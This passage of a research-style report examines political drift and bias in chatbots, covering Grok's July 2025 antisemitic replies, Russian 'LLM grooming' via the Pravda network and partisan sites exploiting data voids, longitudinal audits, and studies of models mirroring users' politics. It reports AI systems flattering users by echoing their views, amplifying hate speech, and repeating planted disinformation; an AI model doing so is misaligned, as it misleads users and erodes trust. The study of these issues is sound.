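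Grok's replies changed on 8 July after xAI gave each thread more influence over the reply, which allowed a few hostile accounts to steer what Grok posted to everyone else. This could have happened without any rise in antisemitism on X. By xAI's own account, Grok reinforced hate speech that users had introduced, which would be amplification within those threads. But because the episode began with a change at the company, it is not evidence that Grok amplified a shift in what the wider public found acceptable.

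### A feedback loop that took a week

The episode also produced a small but complete feedback loop, in which one model's output became public text and the next model retrieved it, without either model being retrained. People turned "MechaHitler" into a meme that spread across the web. Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet, found the meme and answered "MechaHitler". Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation from 15 July, a week after the original posts.

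xAI's repair was another instruction. It told Grok not to trust the web or X on questions about its own identity, and to avoid searching in those cases. That works for a narrow subject on which the company knows the right answer. It would be much harder to write such a rule for immigration or abortion, where the posts that a chatbot retrieves may include both earlier AI output and genuine changes in public opinion.

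### How often does Grok post toxic replies?

Migliarini and colleagues covered a longer period, from March to early October 2025. They collected 1,098,394 posts by Grok and the people talking to it, from 182,707 public conversations, and ran Grok's replies through Detoxify, a program that scores text for several kinds of abuse. Detoxify flagged 366 replies, or 0.09%, which implies that Grok wrote about 400,000 of the posts.

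| Reason for the flag | Replies |
|---|---|
| Obscene language | 150 |
| General toxicity | 117 |
| Insult | 63 |
| Sexually explicit | 36 |
| Threat, identity attack or severe toxicity | 0 |

Three people then read all 366 conversations to see what had led to the toxic replies. Something in the conversation had usually prompted them, and two patterns were common. In one, a user asked Grok to play a character. For example, one user asked it to translate a message of condolence about floods in Nepal, with curse words, in the voice of the rapper Snoop Dogg. In the other, Grok copied a user's tone. After one user swore at it and used a slur, Grok used profane slang to answer a question about boiling meat, though its explanation was accurate. Copying a user's tone is different from agreeing with their politics, which is sycophancy.

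One of the insulting replies gives that day's date as 17 March, so Grok was already capable of abusing users almost four months before the July code update. This supports the view that the update brought out an existing tendency.

The rate of 0.09% is too low because X and xAI delete some of Grok's worst posts, and the researchers could only count posts that were still online when they collected them. If Grok wrote 1,000 toxic replies out of 400,000, a rate of 0.25%, and moderators deleted 600 of them, a researcher arriving later would count 400 and calculate a rate of 0.1%. Deletion lowers the measured rate whenever moderators remove a larger share of toxic posts than of ordinary ones, so Migliarini and colleagues describe their figure as a conservative lower bound.

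The table shows no identity attacks, although the collection covers 8 July, when Grok repeated stereotypes about Jews and praised Hitler. This suggests that much is missing. Besides deletion, sampling probably played a part. The researchers had halved their sampling rate that month, to about 150 conversations every six hours, so they would have collected only about 400 from the 16 hours in which the update was live. Detoxify may also have missed some posts. Replies were checked for identity attacks only if they scored very high for overall toxicity, and bigotry without swearing may not score that high.

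Some of the flagged replies, however, are merely vulgar, and swearing alone breaks few political norms. The figure is good evidence that Grok was civil most of the time, but weak evidence of how often it made bigoted claims in polite language. An average over seven months also obscures short bursts, such as the 16 hours in July, which made up about 0.3% of the period.

### What people ask Grok to do in public

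Most requests to Grok seek information or ask it to check a claim, rather than try to provoke it. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 requests and replies from March to May 2025, using another language model to sort the requests by purpose. About 37% asked for information, 18% asked Grok to check a claim, and 12.5% asked it to take part in a debate, for example by saying who was right. Requests for harassment made up 0.4%. Politics was the most common topic, appearing in 38% of exchanges.

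Users often treat Grok as a judge. In one conversation in the @GrokSet collection, a user asked which of three candidates a Nigerian voter should prefer for competence, capacity and credibility, and Grok gave Peter Obi "a narrow edge". Almost 80% of the requests that Bobek and colleagues studied were replies within existing threads, so Grok usually joins an argument already under way. Grok's median reply time was 2.68 minutes.

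That is much faster than Community Notes, the system in which X users write and rate corrections. Notes that raters found helpful typically appeared 21 hours after the post. In 86% of those cases, someone had asked Grok about the post before the note appeared. But Bobek and colleagues cite research by Renault, Mosleh and Rand in which Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers only 54.5% of the time.

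The median Grok reply in the sample received 44 views and no likes, and 77% of users asked Grok only one question. Migliarini and colleagues found that Grok's posts drew about 38% fewer replies than human posts in the same conversation. But Grok posts in their sample averaged 39 likes, which suggests that a few popular posts attract most of the attention. This comparison is rough because the two samples differ. An ordinary Grok reply probably has little effect on public norms, but one that spreads widely, as the Hitler posts did, might have much more.

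### The dispute over the Pravda network

Grok's extremist replies in July were largely prompted by users who wrote to it directly. People can also influence a chatbot by publishing web pages for it to find. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites run from Moscow, published some 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, described the network in a report archived in the AI Incident Database. The report quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". Researchers call this tactic LLM (large language model) grooming.

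In early 2025, NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2%, and were inconclusive in the rest, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. Some answers that debunked a claim still cited the network's pages.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a very different result. From Manchester and Bern, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions about Kremlin-linked narratives. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, according to a summary by UTS (2025), an Australian university. Pulse Z quotes the researchers as saying that most of those references were there to debunk the material. The references were concentrated in answers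 to questions that mainstream outlets had hardly covered. Alyukov and colleagues call these gaps in coverage "data voids" and argue that a chatbot may cite a dubious site simply because it can find little else.

The choice of questions probably accounts for much of the difference. NewsGuard asked about particular falsehoods that the network had already promoted, which is a good way to find out whether chatbots can fail but a poor way to estimate how often they do in ordinary use. Alyukov and colleagues asked only 13 questions, too few to settle how often chatbots fail, and they describe their study as small. They also let each chatbot decide whether to search the web because, they explain in an appendix, users seldom change that setting. This is realistic, but it makes it harder to distinguish the effects of retrieval from those of training.

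The two explanations can both be right, because a data void makes a planted page effective whether or not its creator had chatbots in mind. Lawfare argues that propagandists exploit these voids by spreading the same specific terms across many sites, until a search for those terms returns mostly their version. Riddle, which covers Russian affairs, also sees no contradiction between the findings.

If this is correct, reliable coverage should weaken the effect, and there is a little evidence that it does. The UTS article describes a test of two of NewsGuard's false claims on ChatGPT and Copilot later in 2025, in which both chatbots called the claims false and linked to fact-checkers. Its author calls the test anecdotal, and the companies may have changed their products in the meantime. Still, it suggests that a planted claim may work best before journalists have noticed it. The volume of propaganda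 would then matter less than how many of people's real questions concern topics with little reliable coverage, which neither audit measured.

### Partisan websites in the 2026 midterms

Local elections are full of data voids. Few outlets cover a typical US House race in detail, and the candidates' supporters have a strong incentive to fill the gap. NPR reported in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) that sites of unknown origin were filling it in competitive House races. ChatGPT used these sites in its answers, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

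Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited a network of sites posing as local news in 19 responses, about half of those NPR collected. When NPR asked which candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. That site had published 16 stories, all about McCann. It was one of ten sites that each promoted a single Democrat, within a larger group of 37 that mostly favoured Democrats. NPR couldn't find out who ran them.

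Sixteen articles are very few compared with the Pravda network's 3.6 million, which again suggests that a lack of competing coverage matters more than volume. The test did not measure whether anyone changed their vote, but it does show that a chatbot can present one side's campaign material as local reporting, which could make a candidate seem more prominent or better supported than they are. The difference between ChatGPT and Google's products also suggests that companies can reduce this problem through how they select and rank sources.

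Chatbots have more sources to choose from when a race is better known. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models the same question about each of 35 Senate races every day for the 18 days before the election, and recorded more than 15,750 answers. The models wrote their own web searches, read some of the results and chose which pages to cite. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites, and almost a fifth were to candidates' campaign sites. More than half of Claude's citations were to news, and it almost never cited campaign or government sites.

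Most pairs of models shared less than 10% of their sources when asked the same question on the same day. A planted page, or a real change in newspaper coverage, may therefore reach one chatbot's users but not another's. It is also hard to guess from a company's politics which sources its model will use. Grok relied on the New York Times more than any other news outlet, about 15 months after xAI had told it to assume that the media are biased.

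## Do models change politically as the public and its governments change?

Planted pages and new posts can change a chatbot's answers within hours. Over months and years, the answers might also shift with the political climate, for example when a country elects a new government or turns against a cause it used to support. To find out, researchers repeatedly ask chatbots the same political questions and check whether the answers change.

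### Why an answer might change

When a chatbot's answer to a political question changes, there are four likely explanations. The developer may have trained a new version on more recent text, which reflected a real shift in what people write. It may have changed the post-training. It may have rewritten the system prompt or adjusted the filters that block some questions and replies. Or the answer may differ by chance even though the system is the same, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. The model is directly following the public only in the first case.

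Post-training alone can greatly change a model's positions. *Value Drifts* (2025) compares models before and after training that favoured answers on one side of an issue. On abortion, DPO training that favoured opposing answers raised their share by 68 percentage points, while DPO training that favoured supporting answers raised theirs by 41 points. With SimPO, another training method, favouring opposing answers raised their share by only 7 points. Two models pretrained on the same text could therefore end up on opposite sides of the issue.

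Users have little chance of telling the four causes apart. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) questioned five chatbot set-ups (one from Mistral, one from Google and three from Anthropic) twice a day for 30 days before the 2026 midterms. Each scored the long-term effect of 40 actions by the last four US administrations on a scale from −5 to +5. Two runs of the same chatbot on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points per action on average. Answers from consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points, probably because Vasilyev shuffled the list each day. Over the following 24 days, the gap grew by only another 0.06 to 0.14 points for every chatbot except Mistral's. Most of the difference between a single run in September and another in October would therefore have been noise.

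Mistral's chatbot was an exception because the company moved Vasilyev's account to a new system on 27 September. Its average confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5, and its scores moved closer to zero. Little changed in the interface except the name of an option. Claude Opus 5 also became more neutral on five days in the week before Anthropic released its successor. The share of actions it scored as zero, normally 2.5% or less, rose to 8% on one setting and 14% on another. Anthropic's published system prompt had not changed, and Vasilyev could not find the cause. Without daily measurements, he could easily have concluded that the election campaign was making chatbots more cautious.

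### Has ChatGPT moved to the right?

In "Turning right?" (2025), Yifei Liu, Yuang Panwang and Chao Gu gave each of several versions of ChatGPT the 62-proposition Political Compass Test more than 3,000 times. Desmarais (2025) reports in *ChatGPT may be shifting ‘rightward’ in political bias, study finds* that the answers stayed in the test's libertarian left quarter, but those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed a "significant rightward tilt" over time. With so many repetitions, even a tiny difference would be statistically significant, so "significant" doesn't mean the tilt was large.

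The researchers suggest that the shift could have come from different training data, interactions with users, or updates to the chatbot. They add that it might reflect a broader change in society's values, since ChatGPT adapts to feedback. But a model does not learn during its conversations. Feedback changes the model only if OpenAI later trains on that feedback, and OpenAI decides how. PsyPost's *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically* quotes the researchers' acknowledgement that they could not isolate every outside influence.

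Later work partly supports them. In *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, using dated version names so that OpenAI could not replace a model halfway through the test. Across 4,000 answers, newer versions appeared less left-leaning, though they still gave progressive answers on personality questions. *Changing Tunes* tracked how models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI answered 200 questions every week for 36 weeks. Most answers were neutral, but over time they drifted slightly to the right and became more hedged. The shifts often coincided with new releases, which suggests that they came more from training than from the week's news.

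Azzopardi and Moshfeghi's audit used the same 62 propositions as "Turning right?" but found the opposite pattern, placing GPT-4 almost at the centre and GPT-5-mini far to the left. Their models wrote essays instead of filling in a questionnaire, and Vasilyev cites research showing that a model's positions can change when it is allowed to answer freely. The two comparisons also end with different models, and GPT-5-mini is smaller than GPT-5.2. Together, these studies give fair evidence that ChatGPT's questionnaire answers have become less left-leaning, but not that chatbots in general have moved right.

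Some changes in models' answers have no political direction. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. GPT-4o's answers changed abruptly around 2 October, when OpenAI replaced the version behind that name. On 3 September, the answers of several Claude and GPT models changed together, although these models had no internet access and the researchers knew of no update that would explain it. Because competing companies make these models, the simultaneous change might have come from the researchers' own equipment.

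The September change was also minor. Before it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically declined to predict the vote by gender and added that Kamala Harris was not the Democratic nominee. Afterwards it still declined, but apologised and added that the nominees were unconfirmed. Harris had won the nomination in August, so both answers were out of date.

### AI Watchman on Israel and abortion

AI Watchman, a monitoring system built by Dai and colleagues, tracks models' refusals rather than their left-right positions. The researchers collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics and fixed the version of each page so that later edits cannot affect the results. Every two weeks, the system sends the pages to models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek with the instruction "repeat after me" and counts how often each model refuses.

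Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, during heavy news coverage of ceasefire negotiations in Gaza. In the first week of September, GPT-5's refusal rate for abortion rose from 0% to 20%. The Texas legislature was debating a bill that week to let private individuals sue distributors of abortion medication, and passed it on 3 September. Metaxa and Engler report that GPT-5's rate returned to its previous level a week later.

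These percentages are based on only about ten pages that the researchers matched to each topic, and GPT-5's entire increase came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". The system also sends each page only once per round, so chance could account for some of the change.

To check for this, Dai and colleagues sent four pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each, after its refusal rate on abortion had risen to 30%. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular rounds. The researchers conclude that refusals on abortion probably increased. But all the repeats came after the increase, so they do not show how often GPT-4.1 would have refused the same pages in August. The repeats also did not include GPT-5 or the pages about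 Israel.

Even if both increases were real, they would not show that OpenAI was responding to events. The company announced no change on either subject. GPT-5 and OpenAI's separate moderation filter showed no increase on Israel, which would be odd if the company had adopted a general policy, although OpenAI may have been testing one on a single model. AI Watchman follows 52 categories in several systems, so some will jump in any given month, and the news will usually contain something that seems to explain the jump. The cause might not have been political, since about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the text's length. The researchers doubt that reason because the model repeated many longer pages.

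### Why researchers cannot go back and check

Metaxa and Engler point out that researchers can never recover a chatbot's past answer to a question that nobody asked at the time. For example, nobody can now put a new question about abortion to GPT-5 as it was in the first week of September 2025. Companies retire old models, and even a saved copy would not be enough, because the answer also depended on that day's system prompt, filters and search results, and increasingly on what the chatbot had stored about the user. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) could compare Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 only because its author had saved conversations with Grok 3 before xAI withdrew it, and the data still could not explain why the answers differed.

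Metaxa and Engler therefore want continuous monitoring, in which independent researchers ask a fixed set of questions daily or weekly and keep every answer. This would show when each change happened and whether it affected one company or several. If voters' opinions later shifted, researchers would also have a record of the answers chatbots had been giving. The monitoring would be expensive because, by Metaxa and Engler's estimate, each question needs 15 to 25 repetitions for a reliable result.

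People who monitor models also need a way to separate real changes from chance. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) adapts a statistical test for this purpose. The researchers ask a model the same questions on two occasions, convert the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measure how similar the two batches are on average. They then shuffle the answers between the batches many times. If the shuffled batches are almost never as different as the real ones, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

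Kröger and Barkett tested a way to detect changes to system prompts by secretly biasing them, such as by telling a model to believe a political conspiracy theory without mentioning it. The test correctly judged whether the prompt had been changed in 95% to 100% of cases. But it cannot identify the reason for a change, because a new model or filter could trigger it just as easily. To find the reason, outsiders would need companies to publish dated records of what they altered.

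### Governments and companies that steer on purpose

Some political changes in chatbots are deliberate. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It restricts federal agencies to buying language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that models should not favour. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts and to update their purchasing rules by March 2026.

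The order does not cover the chatbots that the public uses, but a company that sells to both markets may find it simpler to train one model that satisfies the government. None of the drift studies tests whether this has happened. "Turning right?" appeared months before the order, so the order cannot explain its findings. Companies may also adjust before any rule requires it. Dai and colleagues note that OpenAI changed its moderation policy to prioritise "intellectual freedom" in February 2025, shortly after Trump returned to office.

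Companies have their own neutrality policies, which define neutrality differently. OpenAI aims for objectivity and says that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes OpenAI's test, which uses about 500 prompts, some neutral and some politically loaded, on 100 topics. It measures five kinds of bias, including personal opinions, one-sided coverage and language that inflames the user. OpenAI found that its models were close to objective on neutral prompts and moderately biased on emotionally charged ones, and that GPT-5 was less biased than earlier models. Anthropic aims for "even-handedness", which it tests by giving a model matching requests from opposing sides and checking whether the model treats them comparably.

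Independent tests have produced less favourable results. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, gave models matched prompts about pairs such as Obama and Reagan, or socialism and capitalism. GPT-5.5 wrote a long and severe critique when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam it refused a "blanket attack" and offered criticism of particular governments and movements. GPT-5.5 also scored how consistent each pair of answers was in tone and framing, with 100% meaning no detectable bias. It gave its own answers 38%, and the models ranked in the same order when other models did the scoring. Grok 4.1 Fast had the best score of any commercial model, 47%, and the later Grok 4.3 had the worst, 25%, so newer versions do not reliably become more even-handed.

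Phan and colleagues then trained a small open model on roughly 1,000 prompts, rewarding balanced and helpful answers. The model's consistency score rose from 21% to 62%. If so little training has this much effect, a chatbot's remaining slant is at least partly its developer's choice.

### Can a neutral model be accurate?

The argument for neutrality is that a few companies should not use products with millions of users to favour their own politics, particularly as users may assume the answers are impartial. David Rozado, writing for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, argues that AI systems should be accurate about facts and neutral between lawful views about values.

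Metaxa and Engler reply that the two aims can conflict. They cite research in which training models to be more truthful made them lean further left, and they argue that misinformation is more widespread on the American right. A model that gave both sides' claims equal credit would then be less accurate. Rozado's distinction works for easy cases such as whether abortion is wrong, where a chatbot doesn't need to give an opinion. It helps less with questions such as which side commits more political violence, where the facts can be measured but one side dislikes the answer. Tests based on matched pairs have the same weakness. If the evidence against one policy is stronger than the evidence against its counterpart, a model that criticises both equally will score well but mislead its users.

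Training a model to be neutral can also make it follow political shifts. Phan and colleagues train models by rewarding answers halfway between a left-wing and a right-wing example. Suppose the left's position on an issue is −4 and the right's is +4, so the midpoint is 0. If the right moves to +8, the midpoint moves to +2, and a model retrained to match it moves too, even if most voters have stayed where they were. Developers who define neutrality this way would pass a party's shift on to their models without intending to take sides.

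### Do models follow the public, their owners or their governments?

Companies train their models on much the same web text, so large differences between the models probably come from their owners. Grok stands out most. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), seven of eight models leaned left by 19 to 39 points on a scale from −100 to +100, while Grok's average was slightly right of centre, though not reliably different from zero. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared six models on 107 propositions from the Swedish election campaign, and Grok's positions had the least in common with the others'. Grok leaned against introducing a third legal gender (−0.46), while the other five on average favoured it (+0.83).

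xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, Grokipedia, has a similar slant. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) found that 89% of its biographies of Republican politicians leaned further right than Wikipedia's, while those of Democrats had barely moved on average. Grokipedia therefore widens the gap between the parties compared with Wikipedia. Republicans whose races had received money from Musk's political action committee got no clear extra shift, so this looks like a general slant and not a favour to his candidates.

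Governments influence models most visibly where the law binds the developer. China requires AI output to reflect "core socialist values", and DeepSeek refused 30.9% of AI Watchman's requests on subjects sensitive there, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5. Governments can also influence models indirectly, through the text the models learn from. Metaxa and Engler cite research in which chatbots gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom.

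The American government's influence is harder to see. More than a year after Trump's order, all five chatbots Vasilyev tested still rated the actions of Trump's second administration lowest of the four administrations, at −2.95 on average, and Obama's highest, at +2.65. Chatbots from at least three companies, then, have not adopted the view of the government in power. Vasilyev tested no models from OpenAI or xAI, and the chatbots' agreement doesn't make their ratings correct.

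Models' politics change most clearly with those of their owners, and with those of governments mostly when governments can pressure the owners. The public influences models more slowly, because its views reach them through training text that developers select and reshape. We don't know whether models keep pace with public opinion, because the studies that tracked changes in models' answers did not also track the public's views.

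## Do chatbots repeat a user's own politics back to them?

Most studies of how models' politics change give the model no information about who is asking, but real users reveal more about themselves. Someone who complains to a chatbot about "illegal aliens", or asks it for help with a placard for a climate march, gives a good indication of their politics. If the chatbot's next answer takes that into account, two people with different politics can ask the same question and get different information.

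Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, gave five early chatbots 333 opinions adapted from tweets about abortion, feminism, atheism and climate change. All five agreed more often than they disagreed, about three times as often on average, with ratios ranging from 1.6 to 6.2. Bleick, Feldhus and colleagues, in *German Voter Personas Can Radicalize LLM Chatbots via the Echo Chamber Effect*, found a similar tendency when they gave chatbots biographies of German voters and politicians. Biographies linked to the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland influenced the answers particularly strongly.

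### How training rewards agreement

In a common form of post-training, the model writes several answers to each prompt and people rank them. Developers use the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will like. They then adjust the chatbot until its answers score highly on the reward model. People tend to rank answers that agree with them highly, so the chatbot learns to agree with its users.

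A chatbot can learn to repeat users' politics even if no rater wants it to. Suppose conservative and liberal raters write prompts that reveal their views, and each group slightly prefers replies that share them. No single position would please both groups, so the chatbot could learn to agree with whoever is asking. If all the raters came from one party, it might learn that party's position instead. Zanoni Dias, a computer scientist at the University of Campinas in Brazil, points out in *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026) that it is hard to distinguish pleasing a user from giving a correct answer.

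A chatbot also needs a view to agree with, which users may state outright or reveal gradually. According to MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* (2026), the context of long conversations can lead a model to mirror the user's viewpoints. The view can also come from someone other than the user. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) predicts that replies people write with AI on forums such as Reddit will affirm the position already present in the discussion.

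### The Campinas study

Soares, de Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, tested whether models respond differently when the prompt states the user's political side. They had 21 models rate each statement in 56 pairs of opposing statements about Brazilian politics, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The system prompt was empty, said that the user identified with the left, or said that the user identified with the right.

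A model's position on a pair is its rating of the right-wing statement minus its rating of the left-wing one. A model that rates the right-wing statement +1 and the left-wing one −1 scores +2. Scores run from −4 on the left to +4 on the right. With no information about the user, 20 of the 21 models scored below zero on average. All 21 moved towards the user's side when they had information about it, and most crossed from left to right for a right-wing user. These shifts were often larger than the differences between the models' starting positions.

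The models moved most on the economy and security, and least on democratic institutions, corruption and justice. Larger models did not reliably move more or less than smaller ones. Most models moved further for right-wing users than for left-wing users. However, AI models wrote the statements, and Soares and colleagues acknowledge that one side's statements may be easier to endorse than the other's.

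The researchers add up each model's two shifts to get a "chameleon index" from 0 to 8. A low score can be misleading. Llama 3.1 8B shifted the least of any model, yet it agreed with more than 90% of the statements regardless of who was asking. Since the statements came in opposing pairs, it must often have agreed with both sides, so its ratings cancelled out.

The set-up probably also encouraged large shifts. System prompts normally contain instructions, so one containing only the user's politics could look like a hint about how to answer. The models had to reply with one of five fixed ratings, which left no room to explain or decline. But the finding doesn't depend entirely on this format. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), which covered ten models and ten topics in three countries, found that models' positions also shifted with a user's choice of terms and the political assumptions in a question.

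### Tone, facts and positions

A chatbot can agree with a user in several ways. It may agree only in tone, telling an angry user that it understands their frustration and then rejecting everything they have said. It may take no side but mention mostly facts that support the user's position. Or it may endorse that position outright.

Both users and reports of research can misjudge how a chatbot responded to a user's views. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes an experiment in which most participants could tell whether a chatbot had agreed with them, but some missed its disagreement, possibly because it was so respectful. La Banca writes that the models in the Campinas study omitted facts that conflicted with the user's views. But the study's ratings contained no facts to omit, so they are evidence only about which positions the models endorsed.

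### Six chatbots on abortion

For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, the political scientist Joan Timoneda held 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. In a typical conversation, an invented user explains their view of abortion over several messages, asks "So should abortion be legal?" and then presses twice for a direct answer. The users fall into five groups, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, with 50 conversations for each kind of user. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Answers that only acknowledged the user's opinion or described both sides counted as taking no position.

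| System | Answers taking no position | Positions analysed | Movement towards the user, per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 649 | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 65 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 122 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 178 | 1.53 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 135 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | 0 | none to measure |

GPT-5.5 averaged 8.4 with strongly liberal users and 4.8 with strongly conservative ones. The other systems all usually declined to take a side, so their figures describe a minority of their answers. Timoneda tested the result by assuming that every missing answer pointed whichever way would weaken it most. On abortion, only GPT-5.5's movement towards the user held up under this demanding test.

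Claude treated users differently mainly in whether it took a position. It did so in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and about 3% of its answers to everyone else. Some of the positions it gave those conservatives were liberal, so taking a position did not necessarily mean agreeing with the user.

A refusal can also come too late to keep a chatbot neutral. DeepSeek and Mistral declined most direct questions about abortion, but only after responding to the user's opinions. DeepSeek's replies to the last of these opinions averaged 2.9 with strongly conservative users and 6.9 with strongly liberal ones, while Mistral's averaged 3.7 and 8.3. Grok, however, argued against strongly liberal users. This part of the analysis was exploratory, meaning that Timoneda had not registered it in advance.

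### Where chatbots did not follow the user

All six systems condemned Nazism just as firmly when the user expressed mild sympathy for the Nazi period. On climate change, GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave almost identical answers to strong sceptics and to people who strongly accepted the evidence. Gemma took no position in about half of its answers to sceptics.

Grok's answers changed more with the user's views. On a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus, its climate answers averaged 9.6 when the user had revealed no views and 6.8 when the user was strongly sceptical. But the average also fell to 8.4 for users who strongly accepted the evidence, so mirroring cannot explain the whole drop among strong sceptics.

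When the subject was pineapple on pizza, every system moved towards the user's opinion. The systems that hold back on politics are therefore capable of mirroring, and Timoneda concludes that their developers chose this restraint. Developers also have reasons to allow mirroring. People can quote a clear answer on abortion as the company's position, and a refusal is unhelpful. An agreeable answer means telling different users different things, but this can easily go unnoticed because no user sees what the others receive.

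The audit also tested whether a chatbot guesses a user's other political views from one opinion. After the questions on abortion, users asked whether people should have free access to guns. Only Grok's answers followed the user's views on abortion in the usual left-right pattern. When it took a position with strongly anti-abortion users, it said "Yes" 35% of the time (only 16 answers). It never said "Yes" to users who supported abortion rights. The overall pattern was statistically clear when GPT-5.5 scored the answers but not when Claude did.

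### Grok 3 and Grok 4.3

Timoneda had run the same abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before testing Grok 4.3. Each version gave 150 answers to each kind of user. The table shows the average score of the answers that took a position, with the number of those answers in brackets.

| User | Grok 3 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 9.2 (34) | 4.4 (44) |
| Moderately liberal | 5.1 (44) | 5.1 (22) |
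| Undecided | none (0) | 3.3 (10) |
| Moderately conservative | 1.9 (20) | 3.6 (50) |
| Strongly conservative | 0.0 (2) | 0.8 (24) |

Grok 3 agreed with users on both sides when it answered. Grok 4.3 still leaned towards conservatives but no longer gave strongly liberal users the answer they wanted. Its answers to moderate conservatives became less restrictive, so not all of its answers moved right. If refusals count as 5, the averages for the two versions are 5.1 and 4.7, which show very little of this pattern.

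The samples are small. Grok 3's score for strong liberals comes from 34 answers, 28 of which it gave only after the user had pressed twice, and its score for strong conservatives comes from two. GPT-5.5 alone scored both versions, and the comparison was not part of the registered plan. The change for strong liberals is large enough to take seriously, but the other rows are much less certain.

The comparison also shows how mirroring can conceal a shift in norms. Suppose a chatbot's liberal users become more liberal and its conservative users equally more conservative. If the chatbot follows both, the gap between its answers widens while their average stays the same. The chatbot would be echoing polarisation, but an audit that reported only the average would miss it. If its answers went further than its users' own views, it would be amplifying polarisation. GPT-5.5's answers to strong conservatives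 were less extreme than those users' views, and its average answer to people who firmly opposed abortion was close to the middle of the scale.

### What real ChatGPT users received

Invented users state their politics far more clearly than most people do. In the four days before the November 2026 midterms, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy tested ChatGPT through the accounts of 160 Americans in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine (*What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). A browser extension sent the same questions through each account four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered Senate candidates' positions, the administration's record, local election news and whom to vote for.

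With memory on, ChatGPT can draw on earlier conversations, even if the user never asked it to remember anything. The participants told the researchers their party, but the researchers did not pass this on to ChatGPT. Two AI judges then rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without being told which were personalised.

The researchers also compared unpersonalised answers with each other to allow for chance. The difference in slant between a personalised and an unpersonalised answer was 0.12 standard deviations larger than the difference between two unpersonalised answers, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Personalised answers also moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party. The judges found an outright recommendation in only two of 576 answers to questions about how to vote.

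The slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised, which is closest to choosing facts the user would find agreeable. Their tone and sources did not differ substantially. A reader would struggle to notice the slant, particularly without seeing the answer they would have received with memory off.

This is the most realistic evidence available, and its effect is tiny compared with the shifts in the scripted studies, although the studies measure different things and their numbers are not directly comparable. A smaller effect makes sense because old conversations about recipes and work give a model less evidence of a user's politics than several recent messages defending a view. The results are preliminary, and the Princeton comparison may also miss some personalisation because, as CITP notes, ChatGPT often has access to a user's name and approximate location even with memory off.

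### What flattering answers do to people

Even a little agreement could matter if it makes people surer of themselves. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing posts where the community had decided the writer was in the wrong. On average, 11 models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

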